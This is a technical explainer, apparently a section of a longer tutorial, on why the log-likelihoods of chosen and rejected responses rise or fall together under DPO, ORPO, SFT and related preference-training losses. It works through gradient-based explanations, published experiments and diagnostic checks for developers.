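| 2.5 | Above | 10 − 4.8 = +5.2 | 12 − 9 = +3.0 | +2.2 |

The margin grows in every row, but by less as the push on the chosen response gets stronger. Each extra unit of d_w adds 4 to the chosen response and 4.8 to the rejected one, because the rejected response has the larger gradient and so changes more under the same update. Once the ratio passes 5.25, the rejected response rises faster than the chosen one and the margin shrinks. Chen and colleagues match the region above the band with both responses rising, the chosen one faster, but the condition only guarantees that both rise, so the margin has to be checked separately.

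SFT on the chosen response alone is the extreme case, where d_l is zero. For this pair, it would raise the log-likelihood of the chosen response by 4 and that of the rejected one by 4.8.

On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the band is the norm ratio, which is 1.5 here. A ratio there has the most room, proportionally, to move in either direction before the split is lost. Reward calibration, which Chen and colleagues propose, rescales the two pushes to keep their ratio near this midpoint.

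Developers already set the ratio when they pick a loss, often without thinking of it that way. IPO keeps d_w and d_l equal, as DPO does. CPO adds an SFT term for the chosen response, which makes d_w larger than d_l. SimPO divides each log-likelihood by the response's length, so its ratio is the length of the rejected response divided by that of the chosen one. For the pair above, SimPO's ratio would be in the middle of the band if the rejected response were one and a half times as long as the chosen one.

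### The same data with opposite results

In the two TL;DR runs that Yuan and colleagues report, the log-likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses rose for Mistral 7B and fell for Llama-3 8B. Both runs used DPO with β at 0.1 and started from instruction-tuned models with no further SFT. They also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and keeps the original ones frozen.

DPO pushes equally on the chosen and rejected responses in both runs, so the single-pair calculation suggests that the runs differ because of their gradients. The chosen responses would mostly have had the larger gradients in Mistral, and the rejected responses in Llama-3. The gap in size need not have been big. Yuan and colleagues measured cosines of roughly 0.8 to 0.9, and at those values the two curves can move in opposite directions only when the gradient norms are within about 11 to 25% of each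 other. But the two models differ in many ways, and one run of each can't show which difference mattered.

The Mistral run also fits poorly with a remark elsewhere in the same paper that DPO's curves tend to fall. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* similarly says that DPO typically widens the margin by making rejected responses less likely rather than chosen ones more likely. That is a reasonable first guess about a new run, but the Mistral run shows that the direction of the curves depends on the model as well as the loss.

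Sasaki and Sato followed a fall in both curves for much longer than most training runs last. They trained GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, on 100 pairs from HH-RLHF and recorded the average log-likelihoods:

| Pass over the data | Chosen | Rejected | Raw margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −247.2 | −258.9 | 11.7 |
| 100 | −280.5 | −334.5 | 54.0 |
| 1,000 | −308.3 | −436.9 | 128.6 |

Both curves fell much more slowly later on, as one would expect, since DPO's pushes shrink as the margin grows. The later 900 passes lowered the chosen average by less than the first 99 had. At first the chosen responses lost 0.44 for every 1 that the rejected responses lost, but later they lost only 0.27. Within each pair, DPO pushed on the two responses equally throughout, so either the gradients had changed or different pairs now accounted for most of the updates. The second explanation is plausible, because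 pairs that are already well separated contribute almost nothing by then.

### Measuring the band during training

Chen and colleagues tracked the band directly in Pythia-410M, Pythia-2.8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Their main dataset was UltraFeedback Binarized, which has about 64,000 prompts and uses GPT-4's scores to choose the preferred response. Each main run made one pass over the data, with 32 pairs per update.

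The cosine was typically positive and below 1, so the band usually existed but had limited width. On Pythia-410M, the ratio of the pushes repeatedly dropped below the band under DPO and IPO, and both log-likelihoods fell. Under CPO, the ratio was often near or above the upper end of the band, and both log-likelihoods rose. The same association was stronger on Pythia-2.8B. It was milder on Qwen2.5-7B under DPO, where the ratio fluctuated around the band and the chosen log-likelihood drifted slowly down.

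In DPO, the ratio of the pushes is always exactly 1 for a given pair, so a pair drops below the band only when the band itself moves, as the norms and the cosine change during training. A pair can therefore start inside the band and leave it without any change to the loss or its settings. This is one way a chosen curve can rise early in a run and fall later.

A wide band doesn't guarantee a split either. CPO's low cosine gave it a wide band, but it often pushed the chosen response too hard to stay inside. DDRO, a loss that scores the chosen and rejected responses separately, also landed outside the band on Pythia-2.8B. Measuring the gradients in a run is therefore more informative than knowing which family the loss belongs to.

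The evidence comes mostly from comparing plots by eye, and at least one case doesn't fit well. With reward calibration applied to CPO on Mistral-7B, the ratio stayed mostly inside the band, but the two curves still fell together for short intervals. Chen and colleagues reply that the band describes a single instant, so a run can enter the desired pattern and leave it again. That is true, but the condition should still predict the correct direction at each instant. The curves may have fallen together when the ratio was outside the band, or because of parts of training that the calculation ignores.

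Measuring the band takes fairly little compute. Full gradients require a backward pass through the whole model for each response, but Chen and colleagues used only the parameters nearest the output. On Mistral-7B, this gave a band of similar width and trend to the full calculation. A developer who has set aside fixed pairs could compute both norms and the cosine for a sample of them at each checkpoint. Under LoRA, the gradients should cover only the added parameters, since the frozen ones don't move, so the same model can have a different band than under full fine-tuning.

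### What the calculation leaves out

The two formulas are first-order approximations that treat each log-likelihood as linear over one step, so the error grows with the square of the learning rate. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation can be loose, and Chen and colleagues use it to work out directions, not to predict exact trajectories. Even when each step is small enough for the approximation to hold, a plotted curve adds up hundreds of steps, each with new gradients.

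A more serious simplification is that the update comes from one pair. Real training averages over a batch, so the change in one chosen response is

change in chosen ≈ η × average over pairs j of ( d_w,j ⟨g_w, g_w,j⟩ − d_l,j ⟨g_w, g_l,j⟩ )

where the subscript j marks the pushes and gradients of the j-th pair in the batch. The earlier formula is the term in which the pair meets itself. In a batch of 32, that is one term out of 32, although often a large one, because a gradient always has a cosine of 1 with itself.

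Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* writes the first step over a whole dataset as the average chosen gradient minus the average rejected gradient. Any overall difference between chosen and rejected responses, such as length or tone, therefore affects every pair from the first step, including pairs where that difference is absent or reversed.

Held-out pairs are an even clearer case, since training on other pairs causes all the movement in their curves. The single-pair formulas strictly describe only pairs in the current batch, but they can still be a good guide if the held-out pairs resemble the training pairs.

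The optimiser also affects how the curves move. Most language-model training uses Adam or a variant, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of that parameter's usual gradient size. *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, analyses a simplified version of Adam that holds these scales fixed and ignores earlier gradients. It shows that the inner product still applies, but each parameter's contribution to it is multiplied by its own scale factor.

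That rescaling can change the pattern even when the loss, the pair and the model stay the same. For example, a model with two parameters might have a chosen gradient of (1, 2) and a rejected gradient of (2, 1). Both squared norms are 5 and the inner product is 4, so plain gradient descent with equal pushes of 1 gives a split, with the chosen response rising by 1 and the rejected response falling by 1. If the optimiser shrinks updates to the second parameter to a tenth, the squared norms become 1.4 and 4.1 and the inner product becomes 2.2. Both responses then fall, the chosen by 0.8 and the rejected by 1.9. If the optimiser shrinks the first parameter's updates instead, both rise, the chosen by 1.9 and the rejected by 0.8.

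The band still exists under fixed scaling if the norms and the cosine include the scale factors. Chen and colleagues trained with AdamW, an Adam variant, but their published procedure uses unscaled gradients, so their bands approximate the ones that applied in their runs. Adam's updates also include momentum from earlier batches, which no formula based only on the current gradients can capture.

### When the chosen response falls and the rejected one rises

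In the remaining combination, the chosen response's log-likelihood falls and the rejected response's rises, which is the opposite of what training on the labels is meant to do. A small plain-gradient step on one pair can't cause this when both pushes are positive, because the ratio of the pushes would have to be both below and above the band. If the pattern appears and persists, the cause is something outside the single-pair calculation.

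**Reversed labels.** *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) multiplies the margin by a label of +1 or −1, so reversing the label reverses the direction in which training pushes the pair. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which tries to correct wrong labels during training, also notes that a flipped pair turns the labelling error directly into a gradient on the policy.

The effect of wrong labels on the plot depends on how many there are. If a data-loading script swaps the two columns for the whole dataset, the training log looks normal, because the curve marked "chosen" belongs to the worse response and rises as usual. The problem shows up only on a probe set whose labels have been checked separately. If only a few labels are wrong, the correctly labelled majority may push those pairs in the right direction, against their own labels. Their "chosen" curve then falls and their "rejected"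 curve rises, which makes them good candidates for relabelling. Correctly labelled pairs that are exceptions to a general tendency in the data can show the same pattern, so someone has to read the pairs before relabelling or removing them.

A sign error in the loss makes training raise the likelihood of rejected responses relative to chosen ones. The reported loss still falls smoothly, but a margin that the code calculates separately and correctly becomes more and more negative. Reward accuracy well below 50% on the training pairs is a quick warning of this bug.

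IPO can produce a similar-looking pattern that is harmless. Its pushes on the chosen and rejected responses both equal 2 × (target − relative margin), so they turn negative when a pair overshoots its target. The loss then pulls the margin back, which can temporarily lower the chosen response's log-likelihood and raise the rejected one's.

**Interference between examples.** Suppose the pair from the numerical example is in a batch whose other pairs change the log-likelihood of its chosen response by −2 and that of its rejected response by +6, in the same units. The pair's own contributions are −0.8 and −4.2, so the total changes are −2.8 and +1.8. The rejected response becomes more likely, even though the label is right and the code works, because the other pairs' effect on it is larger than the pair's own.

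Experiments on real models give some indirect evidence of this. *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024) ranks evaluation pairs by the difference between their average chosen and rejected log-likelihoods under the reference model. After DPO, this difference had shrunk for the bottom 20% of pairs and grown considerably for the top 20%, in both Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B.

Interference would explain the result, since most of the data may reward features that the hard pairs lack. The difference could have shrunk because the chosen response's log-likelihood fell while the rejected one's rose, but it could also have shrunk with both falling, the chosen one faster, or both rising, the rejected one faster. Only separate chosen and rejected curves for those pairs would show which happened.

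Training with DPO on one affected pair alone helps to tell the causes apart. The run starts from the reference model and takes a few steps of plain gradient descent, with dropout off and a very small learning rate. The margin should grow, because its change is proportional to the squared norm of its gradient. If it shrinks, there is probably a bug in the loss or the scoring. If it grows here but shrinks in the full run, other examples are probably outweighing the pair's effect, and reading the two responses can show whether the chosen one is better.

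## When both rise: learning the style without learning the preference

The simplest way to make both curves rise is to run SFT on the chosen responses alone. Nothing in this training directly pushes down the log-likelihoods of the rejected responses, and they usually rise as a side effect, at least early on, because the two responses in a pair have so much in common.

### Why the rejected response rises too

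Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) point out in *ORPO* that the SFT loss (cross-entropy) does not penalize rejected responses. Raising one token's probability lowers the total probability of the alternatives at that position, but only when the preceding text comes from the chosen response. Once the rejected response diverges from the chosen one, the loss does not cover the rest of its text.

As the one-step calculation showed, SFT on the chosen response also raises the log-likelihood of the rejected one when their gradients point in similar directions, as they did in Yuan and colleagues' measurements.

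*ChainPrune* (2026), a paper on shortening models' written reasoning, includes a preference pair whose prompt asks for the solution of 3^(x² + 4x + 4) = 9^(x + 2). Both responses rewrite 9 as a power of 3, set the exponents equal, subtract 2x + 4 from both sides and solve the quadratic. They differ mostly in wording and in how early certain steps come. A model that learns these steps from the chosen response will also give the rejected one a higher probability.

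Even when the two responses in a pair are less similar in content, they answer the same question in the same language, and often in the same chatbot tone. A model that has only been pretrained has to learn that format too, and learning it raises the log-likelihood of both responses.

### The ORPO pilot study

Hong and colleagues trained OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen responses in HH-RLHF. They recorded the log-likelihoods of the chosen and rejected responses in each batch, and the two rose together. At times the rejected responses had the higher log-likelihood. The researchers concluded that SFT had moved the model towards dialogue but, without a penalty on unwanted responses, had also made those responses more likely.

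The rise in both curves is direct evidence of the side effect, although it comes from one small model. The rejected responses were sometimes ahead, which is harder to interpret. Many models rank the HH-RLHF responses with close to chance accuracy, as reported earlier, so the two groups may have been about level before the first update. The pilot shows that SFT didn't open much of a gap between them, but it doesn't show that SFT moved the rejected responses ahead.

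*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports the same rise in a much larger model, Llama-2-70B-chat, on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The chosen solutions reached the correct answer and the rejected ones didn't. SFT on the chosen solutions raised the log-likelihood of both, with the rejected solutions only slightly lower. DPO with an added SFT term raised the log-likelihood of the chosen solutions and lowered that of the rejected ones. The paper hypothesises that this difference helps explain why its method improved accuracy.

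### The ORPO loss

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimization, adds a penalty for the rejected response to ordinary SFT. It needs no reference model and no separate preference stage. Here P is the exponential of a response's average log-likelihood per token, so a response whose typical token has a probability of 0.3 has P = 0.3. The loss for one pair is

odds(y | x) = P(y | x) / (1 − P(y | x))

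L_OR = −log σ( log( odds(y_w | x) / odds(y_l | x) ) )

L_ORPO = L_SFT + λ × L_OR

The first term of L_ORPO is the SFT loss on the chosen response. The second term falls as the odds of the chosen response grow relative to those of the rejected response. The developer sets the second term's weight, λ.

Hong and colleagues chose the odds ratio because a plain ratio of probabilities lowered the likelihood of rejected responses too much. When they tried the plain ratio on UltraFeedback, the average log-likelihood of rejected responses quickly dropped below −4 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of less than 0.02. With the odds ratio, this happened only after the model had begun to overfit.

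Their gradient formula also gives the two pushes, here on the per-token log-likelihoods:

d_w = 1 + λδ / (1 − P_w)

d_l = λδ / (1 − P_l)

The factor δ is 1 / (1 + odds ratio), which shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, much like DPO's weight. The 1 in the first line comes from the SFT term, assuming that term is also a per-token average. If both responses start with P = 0.3, δ is 0.5 and the ratio d_w / d_l is 1 + 1.4/λ. A small λ therefore makes ORPO behave almost like SFT on the chosen response.

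### Three values of λ

Hong and colleagues tested three weights on Mistral 7B with UltraFeedback. The second column gives the push ratio for the hypothetical pair that starts at 0.3, and the other two columns describe the curves they observed.

| λ | d_w / d_l at the start | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 15 | Rises | Doesn't fall |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | Rises | Falls |
| 1.0 | 2.4 | Falls | Falls |

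At 0.1, the two curves also stayed close together. The order of the patterns fits the disentanglement band that Chen and colleagues describe, because the relative push on the chosen response weakens as λ grows.

The fall in both log-likelihoods at λ = 1.0 is more surprising. With a push ratio of 2.4, the single-pair calculation predicts it only if the rejected response's gradient is more than 2.4 times as large as the chosen response's. Gradients can differ that much, since text the model predicts badly tends to have larger gradients, but interference between pairs may also have contributed.

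The same weight gave a different result on OPT-350M with HH-RLHF. At λ = 1.0, the chosen curve rose about as it had in the pilot study, while the rejected curve fell. A value of λ that splits the curves for one model and dataset may not split them for another.

On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers to two-turn questions, Mistral trained with the highest weight, 1.0, did worse than Mistral trained with 0.1 on extraction, maths and reasoning, but better on STEM, humanities and roleplay. Hong and colleagues suspect that the larger weight adapted the model too closely to the chosen responses. Each MT-Bench category has only ten questions, so these differences are weak evidence.

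However, a model can still be a good chatbot if its rejected curve doesn't fall. Hong and colleagues trained one of their released models from Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with λ = 0.1, the combination that had kept the curves close together. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with GPT-4 as the judge, it had a win rate of 11.33% against a GPT-4 baseline. Zephyr β, a well-known model built from Mistral 7B with SFT and DPO, scored 10.99%. Both scores are low by current standards, but they were competitive for models of this size in early 2024.

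### What else rises during SFT

The chosen and rejected curves alone can't show how far the side effect reaches, so Ren and Sutherland trained on the chosen responses for several passes and scored every text in their larger probe set as a continuation of the original prompt.

| Text | Log-likelihood during SFT |
|---|---|
| Chosen response | Rises throughout |
| Chosen responses to other training prompts | Rise throughout, but more slowly |
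| Rejected response, paraphrases of the chosen one, chosen responses from the test set, random English sentences | Rise slightly, then fall |
| Shuffled words of the chosen response, random words | Fall throughout |

The trends were similar in four Pythia models and one Qwen model, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In one run, the log-likelihood of the chosen responses rose from about −130 to about −90 over eight passes.

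Ren and Sutherland explain the curves by two opposing effects. Training on the chosen response pushes up the likelihood of similar texts, but it also pushes down the likelihood of all texts other than the chosen one, because the probabilities at each token position must sum to one. As the model fits the chosen response, its updates get smaller and the upward push on similar texts fades, so the downward push dominates. Scrambled text gets almost no upward push, so its likelihood falls from the start.

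Greater similarity should delay the fall in log-likelihood, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* reports some support for this. The log-likelihood of chosen responses from the test set, which are mostly conversational replies, generally started to fall later than that of random sentences, which are mostly descriptions.

This pattern qualifies the result of the pilot study. If Ren and Sutherland had stopped training early, their plot would have shown both curves rising. They made repeated passes over 5,000 examples, which gives a model ample opportunity to memorise the exact chosen responses. Hong and colleagues' standard SFT runs made a single pass over the whole dataset, so their rejected curve may not have reached the point where it starts to fall.

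Some of the similarity is stylistic. When Ren and Sutherland trained a model on ChatGPT's paraphrase of a response, the log-likelihood of other ChatGPT texts rose more than that of the original response, even though the original had the same meaning. This may matter a lot for current datasets, where models write most of the responses. If the same model or model family wrote both responses in a pair, training on one could raise the log-likelihood of the other for reasons unrelated to its quality.

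They also found that paraphrases that kept a response's format had higher log-likelihoods than those that kept its meaning, and took this as a sign that SFT may favour format. That evidence is weaker, because texts can differ in likelihood before training.

Training also makes the model steadily more likely to answer one question with text from the answer to another training prompt, which is a less welcome side effect. Ren and Sutherland propose this as an explanation for one kind of hallucination.

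### Harmless adaptation or failure

Whether a rise in both curves is a problem depends on what the training was for. If both responses are acceptable and one is slightly better, the model may just be learning to write dialogue or proofs. If the rejected response contains dangerous instructions that the developer wanted the model to stop producing, the same rise is a warning sign.

A rise in the log-likelihood of rejected responses need not be harmful. *SLIME* (2026) argues that these responses are often fluent and partly correct, so sharply lowering their likelihood can impair the model's ability to produce valid syntax or reasoning. Its loss therefore penalises very low token probabilities in rejected responses.

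Ren and Sutherland deliberately raised the likelihood of the rejected responses by including them in SFT before running DPO as usual. Before DPO, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers to those of a conventionally trained one in 47% of comparisons. After four passes of DPO on each model, ChatGPT preferred this model's answers in 69% of comparisons and Claude in 60%. The researchers attribute the improvement to a weaker *squeezing effect*, their name for what happens when training pushes down an already unlikely output: probability moves towards the model's most likely output and away from most others. After the extra SFT, the rejected responses were no longer so unlikely when DPO began pushing them down. The advantage appeared only after DPO had lowered the likelihood of those responses again, so the experiment doesn't show that it is good to stop training when both likelihoods have risen.

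The hypothetical runs below show how to tell a harmless rise from a harmful one. All responses are 100 tokens long, and the first four rows give changes since the start of training.

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen log-likelihood | +12 | +12 |
| Rejected log-likelihood | +5 | +11 |
| Log-likelihood of unrelated replies | +5 | +1 |
| Raw margin | +7 | +1 |
| Samples with the unwanted trait, before and after | 6%, 3% | 6%, 10% |

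In run A, the rejected response gained no more log-likelihood than replies to unrelated questions. The model has become better at this kind of text in general, as expected from harmless adaptation. In run B, the rejected response gained far more than the unrelated replies and almost as much as the chosen response, so the model has learned something specific that the chosen and rejected responses share. That could still be harmless, as with the two solutions to the equation, where the shared steps are correct.

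The unrelated replies should come from held-out data. Chosen answers to other training prompts are a poor baseline because SFT directly raises their likelihood, so almost any rise in the rejected response's likelihood would look like general adaptation by comparison.

The raw margin shows whether the model is learning the preference along with the style. Run A's margin grew by 7, while run B's barely changed. But a growing margin doesn't rule out harm, because the rejected response can become much more likely while the chosen one gains even more.

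The most direct test for an unwanted behaviour is to sample from the model. The exact rejected text will almost never appear, so the developer should sample answers to held-out prompts before and after training, with the same settings, and count how many have the unwanted trait. Detecting a rare trait takes many samples. If none of 300 answers has it, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 1%.

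The starting point also matters, because developers often run SFT on the chosen responses just before DPO. A plot that begins with DPO leaves out any rise in the rejected responses' log-likelihood during SFT. If a rejected response's log-likelihood rises by 20 during SFT and then falls by 8 during DPO, the plot shows only the fall, even though the response is still about 160,000 times more likely than it was before SFT. Scoring the same pairs with the model from before SFT shows the earlier rise.

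## When both fall: the causes

In a small DPO step on one pair, both log-likelihoods fall when the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is larger, but this doesn't explain why both curves fall in so many real runs. Researchers have offered three main explanations, all of which may apply to a single run. The first is statistical. A policy that has moved away from its reference model must, on average, give lower log-likelihoods to the responses the reference model would write. The second concerns the tokens that the two responses share. The third is that the loss is more sensitive to the rejected response's probability than to the chosen one's.

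### A fall to be expected on average

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, argued that chosen responses should become less likely under DPO. Two of the paper's authors had helped to invent the method. Their argument uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

KL(π_ref ‖ π) = sum over all responses y of π_ref(y | x) × log( π_ref(y | x) / π(y | x) )

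It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and positive otherwise. The logarithm in it is the log-ratio from the DPO loss with its sign reversed, so

average of log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) over responses sampled from π_ref = −KL(π_ref ‖ π)

The average therefore starts at zero and can't rise above it, whichever method trains the policy. Probabilities sum to one, so some responses must lose the probability that others gain, and a loss changes the logarithm more than an equal gain does.

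This leaves the chosen curve free to go either way. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference model | Policy | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.405 |
| Rejected | 0.4 | 0.1 | −1.386 |
| Third response | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.405 |

The average is 0.4 × 0.405 + 0.4 × (−1.386) + 0.2 × 0.405 = −0.311, as the formula requires, but the chosen response has become more likely and the rejected response less likely.

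*From r to Q* explains why the chosen curve falls by adding a premise about the reference model. Developers often create this model by running SFT on the chosen responses alone, as the original DPO paper recommended. If the reference model's responses then have exactly the same distribution as the chosen ones, an average over chosen responses is also an average over the reference model's own responses, and the chosen curve has to fall.

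SFT rarely achieves that match. Rearranging the definitions shows what happens when it doesn't:

average chosen log-ratio = KL(chosen ‖ π_ref) − KL(chosen ‖ π)

Here "chosen" is the distribution that the chosen responses come from. Perfect SFT makes the first term zero, leaving only the negative term. But if a small model has imperfectly imitated a much stronger one, the first term is positive, and the chosen curve can rise as long as DPO brings the policy closer to the stronger model. The formulas describe fresh responses, so they may not hold for training pairs that the policy has memorised.

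The evidence in the paper comes from Pythia 2.8B, trained on TL;DR summaries. With SFT before DPO, both implicit rewards declined while the margin grew. Without SFT, the average reward showed little trend and the chosen reward stayed above zero. This fits the argument, but it is one comparison on one dataset. Both curves also fell in Yuan and colleagues' Llama-3 8B run, which skipped further SFT, so the curves can fall without SFT on the chosen responses.

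A large change in the policy doesn't always lower the chosen curve either. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a length-normalised version of DPO with an added SFT term. The rejected reward dropped to −14.2, but the chosen reward stayed between −0.072 and +0.052. The study didn't test the loss without the SFT term, so its results don't show how far the chosen reward would have fallen without it.

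*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* gives a different reason to expect both log-likelihoods to fall. DPO's loss is derived from an optimisation problem that rewards good responses and penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model on any response. The paper proves that the same loss also follows from a weaker problem, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. When the dataset has only two responses per prompt, some response outside it is likely to have at least as high a reward as both of them. In that case, every solution of the weaker problem gives each dataset response at most 1/e (about 37%) of its reference probability, which means both log-likelihoods fall by at least 1.

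The proof shows that such solutions are compatible with the DPO loss, but so are the solutions of the original problem. The proof also does not account for the path that training takes. The paper's experiments do show that a fall can be very persistent. In a run of four passes over TL;DR with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 99.63% of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass became less likely again in every later pass.

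The first thing to check is what data the SFT stage used. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) notes that SFT data may be independent of the preference dataset or consist of its prompts and chosen responses. In the second case, some fall in the chosen curve is unsurprising.

A developer can also estimate the size of the expected fall. Before training, they sample a few hundred responses to held-out prompts from the reference model, using its unmodified probabilities (temperature 1, with no cut-off for unlikely tokens). They later score these responses with both models and subtract the reference model's log-likelihoods from the policy's. The average difference estimates −KL. If held-out chosen responses have fallen by a similar amount per token, the policy's general movement may explain the whole fall. If they have fallen much further, something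 is lowering their likelihood specifically. An average clearly above zero suggests a mistake in the sampling or scoring.

A fall in both likelihoods can do harm even when it is expected. *From r to Q* also warns that running DPO on such a reference model lowers the likelihood of all the data and raises that of responses outside the data, which could cause overfitting.

### Tokens that the two responses share

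According to Yuan and colleagues, *Smaug* (Pal and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO lowered the log-likelihood of chosen responses when the edit distance within each pair was small. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Pal and colleagues responded with a modified loss. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, also warns about pairs with minimal differences and describes using a reward model to select pairs that are distinct enough.

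Yuan and colleagues worked out what one DPO step does to each token when the chosen and rejected responses differ in a single word. In one example, the chosen response is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement", and the rejected response has "negative" instead of "positive".

- **Before the differing token**, both responses have the same token after the same text. The upward and downward pushes cancel, and nothing changes.
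- **At the differing token**, the loss pushes "positive" up and "negative" down. The log-probability of "positive" rises in proportion to 1 − p(positive) + p(negative).
- **After the differing token**, the same words follow slightly different text. The loss pushes "sentiment" up after "positive" and down after "negative", and the two pushes act on much the same parameters.

The analysis assumes, following Pal and colleagues, that the model already predicts the later tokens better in the chosen response than in the rejected one. If so, the downward push on these shared tokens from the rejected response outweighs the upward push from the chosen one, because a badly predicted token has a larger gradient. The tokens then become less likely in both responses.

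Suppose "positive" has a probability of 0.5 and "negative" 0.3. Then "positive" gains 0.8 in the units of the formula. Suppose each later token has a probability of 0.9 in the chosen response and 0.7 in the rejected one, and a single alternative has the remaining probability. Each of these tokens then loses 0.04 in the chosen response and 0.12 in the rejected one. Twenty such tokens in the chosen response cancel the gain from "positive". With more than twenty, the chosen response as a whole becomes less likely, though the margin still grows throughout.

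If the two later probabilities are swapped, each shared token gains 0.12 in the chosen response and 0.04 in the rejected one, and both curves rise. Shared tokens explain why the curves move together, but the direction depends on which response the model predicts them better in. SFT on the chosen responses makes it more plausible to assume that the model predicts shared tokens better there, because it has been trained on them in that context.

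The calculation simplifies by treating the logits as directly adjustable and fully shared between the two responses at each position. A real model also shares parameters across positions, so the probabilities of tokens before the responses first differ can change.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) studies an even simpler case, a "bag-of-words" model that ignores word order and the preceding text. The paper proves that training this model on one pair of equally long responses moves probability towards texts containing only the tokens that most distinguish the chosen response from the rejected one.

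For example, take a vocabulary of four equally likely words, with "very good film" as the chosen response and "very bad film" as the rejected one. DPO raises the score of "good", lowers that of "bad" and leaves the other two scores unchanged. At first, the chosen response's probability rises from 0.016 to about 0.022. But as "good" gains probability, "very" and "film" lose it. By the time "good" has a probability of 0.78, the chosen response has fallen to 0.009, while "good good good" has risen to 0.47.

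The paper also proves that an upper bound on the chosen response's probability falls at every step. In the example, the bound falls even while the probability is rising, so the proof doesn't imply that the probability falls immediately. Language models do take word order into account, which makes endlessly repeating one word much less likely. The example still shows how a shared word can lose probability even when training doesn't directly lower it.

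Yuan and colleagues tested their analysis on GPT-2 small. Each prompt was a short social-media post, such as "1 week to my Birthday!", and the response named its sentiment. The rejected response named the opposite one. After SFT, they ran DPO with the answers in several formats, including these:

| Format | Chosen response | Chosen log-likelihood under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Single token | "Positive." | Rises |
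| Short suffix | "Positive sentiment." | Falls |
| Long suffix | "Positive sentiment based on my judgement." | Falls further |

The gradients behaved as the analysis suggests. When each response was a single token, the cosine between the chosen and rejected gradients soon became negative and stayed negative. When the responses had a suffix, the cosine was positive, and it was higher for the longer suffix. In another format, with shared words on both sides, the gradients for "positive" and "negative" opposed each other, while those for some of the identical tokens were almost parallel.

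The measured gradients in the two suffix formats still met the condition for a split, so the one-step calculation predicted that the chosen response's log-likelihood would rise, but it fell. Yuan and colleagues suggest that their approximation may be too loose here. Interference between examples could also have contributed, since every answer in a format ends with the same words and each update affects all of them. The experiment is good evidence that shared endings matter, but not that the single-pair mechanism explains the whole fall.

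Ordinary preference pairs seldom differ in only one word, so similarity usually needs a broader definition. Razin and colleagues compare the model's internal representations of the two responses, while *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm* looks for pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model.

Similarity between different pairs may also matter. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one step on a single pair made the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. Responses similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, while the effect on unrelated responses was negligible. The paper suggests that this spillover could cause likelihood displacement in larger datasets. This would happen if, say, the chosen response to one prompt resembled the rejected responses to many others.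 The single-pair experiment doesn't test this directly.

Per-token curves are the best check. The developer saves the log-probability of every token instead of only the sum, aligns the two responses with a text-comparison tool, and averages the changes separately for tokens before, at and after the first difference. This explanation fits if the distinguishing tokens in the chosen response rise in log-probability while the shared tokens after them fall. If the distinguishing tokens fall too, the cause is probably something else.

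The developer can also plot each pair's edit distance, divided by length, against the change in its chosen log-likelihood. If near-duplicates account for most of the fall, the developer can remove them in a second run and see whether the average recovers.

### An unequal pull on the two probabilities

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, start from the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability. The loss depends on the logarithms of the probabilities, and the slope of log p is 1/p. The loss is therefore more sensitive to the rejected probability than to the chosen one by a factor of

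π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x)

Suppose the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.001, a ratio of 100. Lowering the rejected response's probability by 0.0005 halves it and adds 0.69 to the log-likelihood margin. Raising the chosen response's probability by the same amount adds only 0.005.

The imbalance grows as the rejected response becomes less likely. Yan and colleagues describe three consequences: the rejected response's likelihood drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing rejected responses, and probability spreads to responses outside the dataset. On this account, the loss eventually does almost nothing to keep the chosen response likely, so its likelihood falls along with that of the rejected response because the two share many tokens and patterns.

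Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, make a similar argument by plotting the loss against the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses. In their plot, the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the chosen probability.

However, training adjusts parameters, not probabilities. The slope of a probability p with respect to a parameter is p times the slope of log p. That p cancels the 1/p, so DPO's pushes on the two log-likelihoods are equal and the factor of 100 drops out of the parameter gradient. Cho and colleagues give the same parameter gradient later in their own paper, with one common weight for both responses. An appendix to *3D-Properties* likewise finds that the gradients for individual tokens are on the same scale, though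 *3D-Properties* maintains that the imbalance still matters for whole sequences.

A much smaller imbalance remains. If the two responses are single tokens at the same position, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001 and the rest spread thinly over a large vocabulary, the gradient with respect to the model's output scores is about 1.1 times as large for the rejected response as for the chosen one. The gap widens if the model is nearly certain of the chosen token. In practice, Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected gradient was larger, which makes a fall in both curves more likely.

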